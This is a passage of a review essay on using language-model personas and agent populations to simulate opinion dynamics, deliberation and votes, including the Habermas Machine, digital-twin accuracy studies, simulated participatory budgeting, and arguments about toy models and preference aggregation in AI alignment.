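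The committed agents show the effect of discussion more clearly. Every agent in all five models stayed on its assigned side when there was no discussion. After discussion, all of GPT-4.1's and Gemini's agents still stayed, but only 60% of Claude Opus 5's did. Another 20% of Claude's agents crossed to the opposite side, and the remaining 20% presumably ended exactly at neutral. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues call this loss of an assigned stance under discussion "alignment drift". The same protocol thus produced near-consensus with one model and two lasting camps with another.

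When agents could choose whom to listen to, the GPT-4.1 agents mostly chose others with similar views and stayed divided, while the GPT-5.6 Sol agents showed no such preference and converged. The division therefore came from the model, but a researcher who used only GPT-4.1 might conclude that letting people choose their sources creates echo chambers. Even the GPT-4.1 agents converged if they all started neutral, so the study concerns how divisions last rather than how they begin.

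The models ranked in much the same order when the topic was a four-day working week. However, both topics are economic, and the survey reduces each opinion to one number. All agents in a run used the same model, all prompts were in English, and each condition had only three to five runs. The control also removed both writing and reading statements. Having agents write statements that nobody reads would show whether putting an opinion into words is enough to change it. The study had no human groups, so it cannot show whether real supporters of subsidies would be as stubborn as GPT-4.1's agents or as flexible as Claude Opus 5's.

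Researchers can vary the network to test whether a result depends on which agents interact. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) placed 100 agents in networks with five levels of homophily, the tendency to have links with similar others. The agents debated whether a ship is still the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. At the start, 50%, 30% or 10% of the agents strongly agreed that it is, and the rest strongly disagreed. After each exchange, an agent could move one step towards its partner's view, move one step away or keep its current view.

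With the small model Llama 3.2 3B, the network made a large difference. When most links ran between the camps, opinion moved towards agreement, even if only 10% of agents had agreed at first. More homophily slowed or prevented this shift. With Gemma 3 4B, opinions hardly moved in any of the networks. Whether networks appeared to matter therefore depended on the model. When the researchers told agents how their neighbours' opinions were distributed, the Gemma agents' opinions also began to move, and homophily affected them too.

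The drift towards agreement may be due more to the wording of the claim than to the question about the ship. Language models often accept positive statements more readily than negative ones, and all the debates used the claim that the ship is the same. Repeating them with the claim that it is different would show whether Llama's agents favour a particular answer or tend to agree with whatever claim they are given. According to the paper, an earlier study with the negative wording found effects that depended heavily on the model. The debates also used only one network for each level of homophily, so the ten runs on each network show how much the debates vary but not how much the result depends on that network's particular links.

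De Marzo and colleagues varied the prompt more systematically, describing the other agents' opinions in five ways, such as a survey or a group discussion. The S-shaped curve appeared every time, but β and h sometimes changed enough that a misaligned majority could last under one wording but not another. The general tendency to conform therefore seems robust in these models, but its effect on any particular question is less certain.

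Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models lean in similar directions across the 100 opinion pairs, which they attribute to overlapping training data and similar alignment goals. If nine models all favour renewable energy, they may be repeating one shared bias. A result that holds across several models, wordings, group sizes and networks is more likely to come from the rules of the simulated society, but it could still reflect a trait common to all current language models.

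### Predicting real people's votes

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system designed to write statements that a group of real people can endorse. The system asks people for their opinions, simulates a vote by predicting how they would rank the possible statements, and then lets them vote for themselves.

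In a typical session, five people each write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and a second uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule and shows the group the leading statements. The participants rank these themselves, and the same rule selects a winner. They then write criticisms of the winning statement, and the system drafts revised versions and repeats the process.

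*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, a later essay on the system, names the Schulze method as the voting rule. This method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and it prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote. An earlier version of the system used utilitarian and egalitarian rules, which the essay describes as more vulnerable to people exaggerating their preferences.

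The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups and made one member of each group the mediator, with a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105. Length affected the ratings, but people still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for it. The human mediators had only brief training, so the result does not show that the system is better than a professional mediator.

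In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To test whether they liked it only because they had put more work into it, the researchers had another 245 people write criticisms and then judge two kinds of revision, one by a version of the system that was given the criticisms and one by a version that was not. People ranked the revisions made with the criticisms higher, so the content of the criticisms made a difference.

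Participants' own views also moved closer together, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator. Tessler and colleagues report that bias in the system does not explain these shifts, and that the findings held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative UK sample. According to the essay, the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minority views more weight than their numbers would. Whether that is a fault depends on how much protection a minority should have.

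According to the essay, the simulated election raised people's ratings of the statements more than any other part of the system did. This was the combined effect of the predictions and the voting rule, so another rule might have worked just as well.

People vote on the statements, so they can reject some of the system's mistakes, but they can choose only among statements that pass the predicted vote. According to the essay, language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to express their views. Such people could lose influence before the real vote, and they would not see the excluded statements.

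The participants also never talked to one another directly, since they wrote their opinions and criticisms in private. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the study's statistics but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic participation. Writing in private protects people from the kind of majority pressure that De Marzo and colleagues measured among agents, but it also keeps them from questioning someone who disagrees with them.

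## How closely language-model personas match real people

The Habermas Machine's predictions were followed by a real vote that could catch bad ones. The simulated transit votes in Chicago and Houston had no such check, and a chatbot that consulted a thousand personas before each reply would not have one either. How far to trust these simulations depends on how closely the personas match real people, which researchers test by asking both the same questions.

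Personas can match real people in four ways. A persona can give the same answers as the particular person it represents. A group of personas can have the same average answer as the real group. The personas' answers can vary as much as people's do, with the same correlations between questions. Finally, an aggregation rule can pick the same winner from the personas' preferences as from the real group's. A simulated vote has to match in this last way, but most studies measure one of the first three, none of which guarantees it.

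### How an accurate simulation can elect the wrong option

A simulation can predict more individuals' preferences correctly than another and still get the majority wrong. Suppose 55% of a population prefers A and 45% prefers B. If a simulation predicts 80% of each group correctly, A wins with 53% of the simulated vote, 44 points from its actual supporters and 9 from B's. If a second simulation predicts 80% of A's supporters and 95% of B's correctly, A still gets 44 points from its own supporters but only 2.25 from B's, so it loses with 46.25%. The second simulation is correct for 86.75% of people, compared with 80% for the first.

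Errors that are equally common in both camps shrink the winner's lead but don't reverse it, as long as the simulation is right about more than half of each camp. If 55% of people prefer A to B, a simulation that is right about only 60% of each camp still gives A 51%. Uneven errors can change the winner, even when the difference is small. If the simulation is right about 70% of A's supporters and 75% of B's, A gets 49.75% and loses.

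A simulation can match the averages, spread and correlations of real people's ratings and still get the result of a vote wrong. Suppose 80% of people rate A at 6 and B at 4 on a ten-point scale, while the other 20% rate A at 1 and B at 9. In a simulation, 80% of personas rate A at 4 and B at 6, and 20% rate A at 9 and B at 1. In both groups, each option has an average rating of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between the two ratings is −1. But A wins the real majority vote by 80 to 20 and loses the simulated one by the same margin. The utilitarian rule produces a tie in both groups, so the simulation gives the right result under that rule but not under majority voting.

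### Predicting one person's answers

Argyle and colleagues (2023) introduced "silicon samples", in which a language model answers survey questions in place of people. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) studied whose opinions language models reflect, and Bisbee and colleagues (2024) warned against replacing survey data with synthetic answers. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) reports that later work found distorted distributions of opinion and exaggerated effects. Many of these simulations gave the model only a few demographic facts about each person. Newer studies add hours of interviews or hundreds of survey answers, and often call the result a digital twin.

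Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 US adults. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and views. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a widely used US survey, took a personality test and played five economic games for money. They repeated the tests two weeks later, which shows how consistent people's own answers are. The researchers removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview or with one another, so that the model could not look up the answers.

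| What the model knew about each person | Survey answers predicted correctly | Correlation on personality traits | Average error in the games (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
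| *The person's own answers two weeks later* | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

Always guessing the sample's most common answer would have scored 59.3% on the survey, so demographics added about one percentage point. Interviews and survey answers added much more, but they did not help with the games, where predicting the average choice for everybody would have given an error of 0.28. An ordinary statistical classifier reached 72.6% on the survey, but it had to learn from other participants' answers to the same questions. The language model did not need those answers, which is its main advantage for simulating a vote on something new.

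Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy in predicting people's answers by how consistently those people repeat their own answers when asked again. By this measure, Park and colleagues' best simulation scores 92%, while guessing the most common answer scores 75%. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of more than 2,000 people who each answered over 500 questions, reports 88% for its digital twins, though that figure looks less impressive in light of the follow-up.

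For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the people from that dataset to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Digital twins of these people, run on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. The accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 83%.

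| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| All of the earlier answers | 74.8% | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| Random answers, no model | 62.9% | 0.00 |

The correlation measures how well the twins distinguish one person from another on the same question. It can improve while accuracy stays the same. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Twins given only their demographics might both answer 3, while twins given more information might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are one point off, but the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

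Hundreds of earlier answers added about nine points in Park and colleagues' study but helped surprisingly little in Peng and colleagues'. This may be because the earlier answers in Peng and colleagues' study were less closely related to the questions the model had to predict. They came mostly from personality, reasoning and economic tests, while the new questions ranged widely. Park and colleagues describe their survey condition as predicting like from like, and their interviews contained the answer to about one in ten scored questions. This difference is a more likely explanation than the choice of model, since Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and never got a correlation above 0.23. Predicting a vote on how a chatbot should behave is probably closer to Peng and colleagues' task, because few people have ever answered a survey about it.

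*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem when models predicted people's personality scores from their writing. Average errors were often low, but only because the predictions stayed close to typical scores. In *PersonaEval*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026) had human judges rate whether simulated app users behaved consistently with their personas, but left the comparison with real users to future work.

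### Group averages

Errors about individuals can cancel out when averaged over a group, but they are often in the same direction. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that a random sample of about ten people would estimate the human average as well as the twins do.

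Imam fine-tuned an open-weight language model to predict the survey answers of groups rather than individuals. The training data were more than 12 million published results from about 40 European countries for groups such as young women or people with degrees. The model receives the national result for a question and predicts how a particular group differs from it. On 278 questions it had not seen, about 4.5% of a group's predicted answers would have had to move to another option to match the real result. Assuming that every group answered like its country gave an error of 5.6% on this measure, and a simple statistical model gave 5.1%.

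An error of 4.5% is small for describing a group but large for predicting a close vote, since it could turn a 54–46 win into a narrow loss. The task is also easier than simulating a new referendum, because the model starts from the true national result. Given the same information, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 had errors of 3.7% and 3.3% on a separate set of new questions, compared with 4.7% for Imam's model. Imam founded the company that sells the model and does not disclose the data sources, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce these results.

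### Too little variety

Personas with the same age, income and party tend to agree with one another more than real people who share those traits. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the digital twins' answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. This lower variation can change the result of a vote even if the personas match each group's average preferences exactly.

Suppose 60% of a town's residents belong to a group in which 55% prefer A, and the other 40% belong to a group in which 90% prefer B. A gets 37% of the real vote, but if every persona gives its group's most likely answer, A wins the simulated vote with 60%. Those answers are right for 69% of residents, which is the best a model can do if it knows only each resident's group. Training a model to be as accurate as possible about individuals can therefore make a simulated vote less accurate. Adding up probabilities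 would fix the error here, because counting each persona in the larger group as 0.55 of a vote for A, and each one in the smaller group as 0.10, gives A the correct 37%.

A persona's opinions are also too consistent with one another. A real voter may want both higher welfare spending and stricter immigration rules, but a persona with a party label is more likely to agree with its party about everything. Park and colleagues found that giving personas richer information reduced this tendency by more than half.

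| | Demographics only | Interview and survey answers | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two questions, ignoring sign | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation with political ideology, ignoring sign | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Share of all variation that lies along one dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% |

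These correlations matter when a vote covers more than one issue, because a simulation can predict the support for each proposal perfectly and still get the result for a package wrong. Suppose two proposals each have 65% support, and people accept a package of both only if they support each one. If the two opinions have a correlation of 0.12, as in the last column, 45% accept the package and it fails. If the correlation is 0.36, as in the first column, just over 50% accept it and it passes.

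Although none of these studies tested this, simulated electorates may also have fewer majority cycles than real ones, because their opinions lie closer to a single line (last row of the table) and are therefore more likely to be single-peaked.

### Whether the same options win

Few studies have compared the outcomes of votes by personas and by people. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) did so using data from an experiment in which 180 university students voted on how to spend 60,000 Swiss francs on 24 possible projects in Zurich. The students used four kinds of ballot: approving any number of projects, approving exactly five, distributing ten points, and ranking their top five. The researchers counted the rankings with a version of Borda count. GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA-2 then filled in 180 ballots of each kind. In some runs, the model received a persona based on the districts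 and types of project that a student had said mattered to them.

The researchers compared individual ballots by dividing the number of projects on both ballots by the number on at least one. They compared the collective rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| | Overlap of individual ballots | Match between collective rankings |
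|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 without personas | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| LLaMA-2 with personas | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4 without personas | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4 with personas | 0.30 | 0.54 |

An overlap of 0.30 means that a student and her persona agreed on slightly more than two of their five projects. The collective rankings matched more closely, with about 77% of all pairs of projects in the same order, but the two groups would not necessarily fund the same projects. The budget covers eight projects of average cost. If the personas' ranking swapped the students' top eight with the students' next eight and changed nothing else, the match would also be 0.54, but the personas would fund none of the students' choices. The match could equally be 0.54 if both groups had the same top eight and disagreed only about the rest.

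The kind of ballot made more difference to the models than to the students. The average match between rankings from different ballots was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. A researcher who used such agents to study voting methods would probably overestimate how much the method matters.

A larger comparison suggests that the aggregation rule can make up for some of the personas' errors. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) created more than 50,000 voting personas for three US national elections and a 2023 vote in which residents of Aarau, Switzerland, decided how to spend part of a public budget. On a measure that compares choices pair by pair, personas agreed with individual voters 84.5% of the time in the US elections, but only 28% in a practice vote in Aarau and under 6% in the actual one, where voters had many more options.

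In Aarau, simulated and human voters matched much better in their collective results than in their individual ballots, especially under two proportional rules, the method of equal shares and Phragmén's rule. Equal shares gives every voter the same part of the budget, and a project wins if its supporters can pay for it together. Agreement between the human and simulated outcomes averaged 69.9% under the two rules. Majumdar and colleagues report that this is 31.6% higher than under the usual greedy rule, which funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Equal shares usually funds more projects, and cheaper ones, and longer lists overlap more easily by chance. But its advantage was still 22.8% when the researchers counted only as many winners as the greedy rule had.

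It makes sense that proportional rules would tolerate errors better. Suppose a bloc with 52% of the voters shrinks to 48% in a simulation. If each bloc votes only for its own projects, the greedy rule may move the whole budget from one bloc to the other, while a proportional rule moves about 4% of it. The same reasoning is grounds for caution about the US result. If personas vote wrongly 15.5% of the time in a 52–48 race, the winner changes if errors against the leader exceed errors in its favour by more than two percentage points of the vote.

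Majumdar and colleagues also found that personas could make up for low turnout, particularly under proportional rules. They removed voters who seemed likely to abstain because of low digital skills, little political engagement or distrust of institutions, and replaced them with personas. This brought the result closer to the one with everybody voting. However, all of these likely abstainers had in fact voted, and people who really abstain may differ from them. A conventional neural network trained on the same personal information matched people slightly better than the language models did.

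A model can fill in the answers that voters did not have time to give. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used an experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, in which volunteers compared randomly chosen pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The 67 policies made 2,211 possible pairs, too many for anyone to judge. Language models fine-tuned on some of the answers predicted others better than a rule that assumed left-wing voters always prefer Lula's policies and right-wing voters Bolsonaro's. A random sample of participants also gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences when a model filled in the missing answers. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, lists the six models in the study. All are small or old by current standards, so newer ones might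 do better.

According to Yang and colleagues, Jarrett and colleagues (2023) had already proposed judging a digital representative by whether the collective decision comes out the same. This standard suits preference aggregation better than individual accuracy does, but a single matching winner is weak evidence, because with two options a coin toss would match half the time. A convincing test would need many votes, including close ones.

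### Stereotypes, wording and memory

Giving a model more information about a person doesn't always make its persona less stereotyped. Peng and colleagues gave each digital twin more than 500 of a person's answers, but the twins' replies were still closer on average to those of twins given only demographics (a gap of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the person's own (0.25). When GPT-4 simulated student voters in Zurich with no further description of them, it strongly favoured transport projects, especially cycling. With personas, the simulated students voted for their own district and interests more consistently than the real students did. The real students gave only about half of their votes to projects in their own district or favourite category, perhaps because they were also thinking of other people.

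Park and colleagues ran a similar test with better results. Simulations given only a person's demographics agreed with that person 61% of the time and with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time. Simulations given interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time.

Some people are also harder to simulate than others, and the resulting uneven errors can reverse a vote. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. In Park and colleagues' survey test, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups was 7.9 percentage points when the agents had only demographics and 5.2 when they had the fullest information. In the earlier example, a five-point gap was enough to reverse the 55–45 vote. The comparison is loose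 because ideological groups are not the same as the supporters of two options, and because the groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they answered.

Other errors push the whole population in one direction. The twins were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes for better healthcare, so the aversion to taxes among Chicago's simulated voters doesn't seem to be a general trait of personas. The twins also accepted algorithmic hiring more readily and found online targeting less intrusive. A simulated public might therefore be too lenient about the rules for AI systems. The twins often answered factual questions more accurately than people do, and were almost perfect on questions about fees and surcharges, which could distort a simulated vote on any technical subject.

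Changes in presentation that should make no difference can alter a simulated vote. When Yang and colleagues reversed the order of the 24 projects, LLaMA-2's new collective ranking had a correlation of −0.2 with its old one. GPT-4's ranking changed less when the list was reversed, but reversing the projects' identification numbers moved some of its least popular projects up the ranking. The agents gave convincing reasons for their votes each time, so reading those reasons would not have revealed the problem. Shuffling the list separately for each persona would at least stop one order from favouring the same projects throughout.

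A model may also reproduce a published result that was in its training data. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option is already selected. The twins showed it strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Imam could not rule out that most of the test surveys were in the base model's training data, so one test used 2,145 group results from surveys carried out after the base model's release. Imam's fine-tuned model still predicted these results more accurately than the national figure did. But its error was 4.6%, compared with 4.1% for assuming that each group differed from the country as much as it had last time.

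Simulated experiments can also correlate closely with real ones while exaggerating the effects. Park and colleagues had their simulations take part in five published studies, and the sizes of the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.92. But simulations given only demographics typically produced effects eight times too large, and even those given the fullest information produced effects five times too large. In one study, the demographic simulations showed a clear effect where people showed practically none.

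### Which remedies work

Collecting more information about each person is the best-supported way so far to make personas match real people. Across Park and colleagues' eight measures of distortion, interviews and survey answers together closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic simulations and real people. Two-hour interviews are expensive, but much shorter ones may be nearly as good. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, preserving about three-quarters of the advantage over demographic simulations.

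Fine-tuning an open-weight model on other participants' answers improved the match further, to 75.2% on the survey, and closed a median of 69% of the distortion gaps. With the same training but only demographic information, the model reached 62.2% and closed 28%, so fine-tuning could not replace the interviews. Fine-tuning also required human answers to the questions being predicted, and a researcher who already has a good sample of those answers may not need a simulation. In the economic games, the fine-tuned model gave nearly everyone the same answer.

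Adding randomness is an easy way to make simulated people more varied, but the added differences don't match those between real people. Raising GPT-4's temperature, the setting that controls how random its replies are, from 1 to 1.5 increased the average difference between two ballots from 0.44 to 0.67. The match with the students' collective ranking hardly changed, falling from 0.39 to 0.37. Park and colleagues' short self-descriptions produced the weakest correlations between questions. The researchers attributed this apparent improvement to noise, because these simulations were the least accurate about individuals. Asking the Zurich agents to reason about their interests before voting made no significant difference to how well they matched people.

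Reweighting personas to fit survey totals, as Wang and colleagues do, can correct averages without making any single persona more accurate. Imam's system uses the model's prediction only where there is evidence that it helps. For each survey, it compares predictions with real answers to half of the questions and sets a threshold for when to use the model's predictions on the rest. In a trial with an earlier version, this kept the model's advantage on opinion surveys. On a transit operator's survey, where the model's adjustments increased the error from 5.1% to 6.2%, the system used the published figures for 98% of the results.

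## When a toy result carries over to a real society

Even if every persona voted exactly as its human counterpart would, the simulation would cover only a single vote on a fixed list of options. A city uses its voting rule year after year on options its residents propose, and the losers can complain to the council. How far a toy result applies to the city depends partly on what kind of result it is.

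A counterexample is the easiest toy result to carry over, because it only shows that a general claim is false. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an annotator who gains by misreporting, which shows that maximising total reward is not strategyproof, whatever real annotators are like. The example doesn't show how common such gains are, so before redesigning a system because of it, a developer would need to know how many annotators could gain by lying and how many of them would notice.

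A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, so applying it to people means checking those assumptions and working out how much a few exceptions matter. Black's theorem guarantees a Condorcet winner when an odd number of voters all have single-peaked preferences. Suppose 6 of 101 voters do not. The theorem still applies to the other 95, and if their Condorcet winner leads every rival by more than six votes, it remains the Condorcet winner however the six vote. Other proofs are more fragile, and in Kraiczy and colleagues' theorem one badly simulated person can make the guarantee useless.

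Some simulations show only that an effect is possible. De Marzo and colleagues' agents could get stuck on an opinion that their model disfavoured, but only when the strength of the majority's influence, β, was above 1. To apply this to a human group, researchers would have to measure β for that group on the question being studied.

A performance ranking is the hardest result to carry over. Max-quantile gave the most equal returns on average in the warehouse experiment, but Alamdari and colleagues chose which worlds to generate. A designer with a different problem needs evidence that her problem resembles those worlds or that the ranking holds in every world she considers plausible.

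### What a society changes

Results from small groups may not hold for larger ones. In Koster and colleagues' four-player game, players who divided the fund equally each got back 0.4 coins for every coin they contributed. With 1,000 players and the same growth factor, each would get back 0.0016. Some problems shrink as the group grows, such as one person's power to shift an average by exaggerating.

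Most simulations also fix the list of options in advance, but in a real society people have to write that list, and the voting rule may influence what they write. This especially threatens rankings of voting rules by performance, because a rule that does well on one list may encourage people to produce a different one. Near-copies of an option also become more dangerous, since an organised group can add them on purpose.

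Conclusions about honesty and effort may not hold when the stakes are higher. People who answer casually when the result affects a few pence may hire advisers when it affects their taxes. Voters also adjust their ballots as they learn how a rule works. Rankings of rules are therefore least likely to carry over when they are based on truthful agents or on people using a rule for the first time.

Simulated agents usually have fixed reward functions, but people's preferences change, sometimes because of the system that serves them. This undermines any welfare score. If a news feed makes its users angrier and then shows them the angry stories they now want, it scores well on their new preferences and badly on their old ones, and nothing in the simulation justifies using one set rather than the other.

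Institutions can make a toy result too optimistic or too pessimistic about a real society. A council may refuse to carry out the winning proposal, which no gridworld allows for. But courts and constitutional rights can stop a majority from taking everything, so the worst cases in a proof may be less likely in a country with these protections.

Finally, people have to accept the procedure. A rule that produces the highest total welfare in simulation may achieve little if the people who lose under it refuse to cooperate. Even people who gain may prefer another rule, as players in the common-pool game did when they chose a simple rule over a planner that earned them more. Either problem could undermine a recommendation based on welfare alone.

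### Reasoning from a simple world to a complicated one

Economists have argued for decades about when a toy result carries over to a real society, often using a model by Thomas Schelling. He placed two kinds of coin on an eight-by-eight grid, leaving some squares empty. Under one version of his rule, a coin stays put if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square where that is true. Sharply segregated areas form, even though a coin would stay put when most of its neighbours were of the other kind. Schelling thought mild preferences might similarly explain racial segregation in American cities.

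Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, argues that applying Schelling's segregation model, in which coins move on a grid, to a real city such as Chicago is induction, not deduction. It is like expecting segregation in Cleveland after seeing it in Baltimore and Philadelphia. We can be more confident in the inference when we can easily see the model as a description of how the world could be. The model's assumptions should fit together and agree with what we know about causes. Sugden compares such a model to a realistic novel, whose events never happened but could have.

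His criterion works well on two results about voting. The thermostat example describes a credible world, since it assumes only that people care about the temperature and know that the system averages their reports. It is reasonable to expect people in a real office with such a system to exaggerate their preferences. Impartial culture fails the test because no known process would make every ranking of the candidates equally likely. Its predictions about how often majority preferences form a cycle are therefore of little use for understanding real elections.

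Language-model personas make the criterion harder to use. An agent that explains in fluent prose why a Houston bus driver opposes a sales tax is more lifelike than any of Schelling's coins. But when reordering the options changed such agents' votes, they gave equally convincing reasons for their new votes. Sugden was writing about models whose workings a reader can follow, whereas a language model's story may be credible even though the process that produced it is unknown.

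Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, ask instead whether the model is based on a well-confirmed theory. A model of the Sun and a single planet leaves out almost everything in the solar system, but astronomers can use Newtonian mechanics to add the other planets and improve the prediction. Such a model can explain how something actually happens. Schelling's model is not based on such a theory, and Reutlinger and colleagues conclude that models like his are sometimes best read as showing how something could happen.

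By this standard, most simulated societies offer only possible explanations. The physics behind De Marzo and colleagues' equations is well confirmed, but only for magnets, and there is no established theory of human opinion for correcting their model to account for friendship, memory or argument. The result that pooled feedback produces a Borda ranking is stronger because it describes a fitting procedure that engineers wrote themselves. They know how it works and can check how far their data depart from the assumptions.

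Researchers often respond to doubts about a model by changing its details and checking whether the result still holds, which philosophers call robustness analysis. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, distinguish three kinds of assumption. Substantial assumptions describe the mechanism under study. Galilean assumptions remove other influences. Tractability assumptions only make the problem solvable, so a result that depends on one is suspect.

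In the warehouse experiment, the substantial assumption is that people's rewards come in arbitrary units. Truthful reporting is a Galilean assumption, and using five warehouses with three states each keeps the problem tractable. If the rules ranked in the same order with twelve warehouses, or with hospitals instead, we could stop worrying that the ranking depends on having five warehouses. We still wouldn't know how the rules perform when agents lie, since the agents in every version would be truthful.

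The main weakness of robustness analysis is that the models may share an assumption that causes the same error in all of them. If each of three studies had a 30% chance of wrongly favouring a rule, and their errors were independent, all three would do so only 2.7% of the time. If one shared assumption caused the error, the chance would still be 30%. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that models cannot have the kind of independence that Kuorikoski and colleagues' argument requires, and that a revised version also fails in most cases, if not all. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova had already objected that models are rarely independent enough. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012) replied in *Robustness analysis disclaimer* by clarifying their original claims.

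Sugden's more basic objection is that changing the grid from squares to hexagons can show that a result holds in other model cities, but not that it holds in a real one. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, answer that he treats models too literally as substitute worlds. They see a model as an aid to reasoning from assumptions to conclusions, and robustness analysis as a check on that reasoning. Both views seem right about different steps. Varying the model can show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, and researchers must then find out whether those assumptions are true of people.

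### Whether preferences are the right thing to aggregate

All of this assumes that an AI system should act on people's combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues reject that aim in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). If they are right, even a perfectly accurate simulation would test methods against the wrong target.

The usual theoretical argument for aggregation is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the system's, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

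U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people meet these conditions. Someone choosing between two careers may find neither better and yet not be indifferent, and then what each is worth to her can't be expressed as a single number. Comparing what options are worth to different people is harder still, and utility theory alone cannot justify any particular comparison.

They also argue that people construct their preferences from values, reasons and social norms, so their answers depend on what they are asked. In one example, most users say that they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted short stories. Adding up these answers may be a fair way to estimate enjoyment, but whether the chatbot should generate the stories also depends on the law and on authors' claims. Similarly, if most annotators are insensitive to some form of discrimination, a system trained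 on their pooled judgements will probably cause harm, and even a perfect simulation of those annotators would reproduce their insensitivity.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' political objection is that no company or government with a realistic chance of building an impartial planner for all humanity has an incentive to do so, and that the attempt could leave its creators' values in control. They would rather have many AI systems, each following standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards, which should be ones that nobody could reasonably reject.

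The strongest reply is that negotiation does not remove the need to aggregate. If majority votes cycle among three draft standards, somebody still has to decide how to proceed. Voting theory applies to rankings of moral standards as much as to rankings of restaurants. The veto for copyright holders that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest for the short stories is an aggregation rule, and people can misuse it by claiming objections they don't have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that preferences are useful information about values, and that a decision procedure need not define what is right.

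When people fail to agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that each group can run its own system if the system hardly affects outsiders. That seems right for a recipe assistant, but not for a self-driving car. They also suggest following the standards that people would hypothetically agree to. This requires predicting the outcome of a negotiation that never took place, which relies on simulated people even more than a simulated vote does and is harder to check. Lastly, they argue that people will agree on norms more easily than on a common scale of value. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by having the same groups attempt both.

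The objection is a more serious problem for the way many studies measure success. Asking personas what they would enjoy and then ranking rules by total enjoyment assumes the utilitarian target that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute. Researchers could meet part of the objection by asking which standard each persona could accept for everyone, but they would need to separately compare those answers with real people's. Results about cycles, near-copies and misreporting don't depend on the utilitarian target, so they hold with either question.

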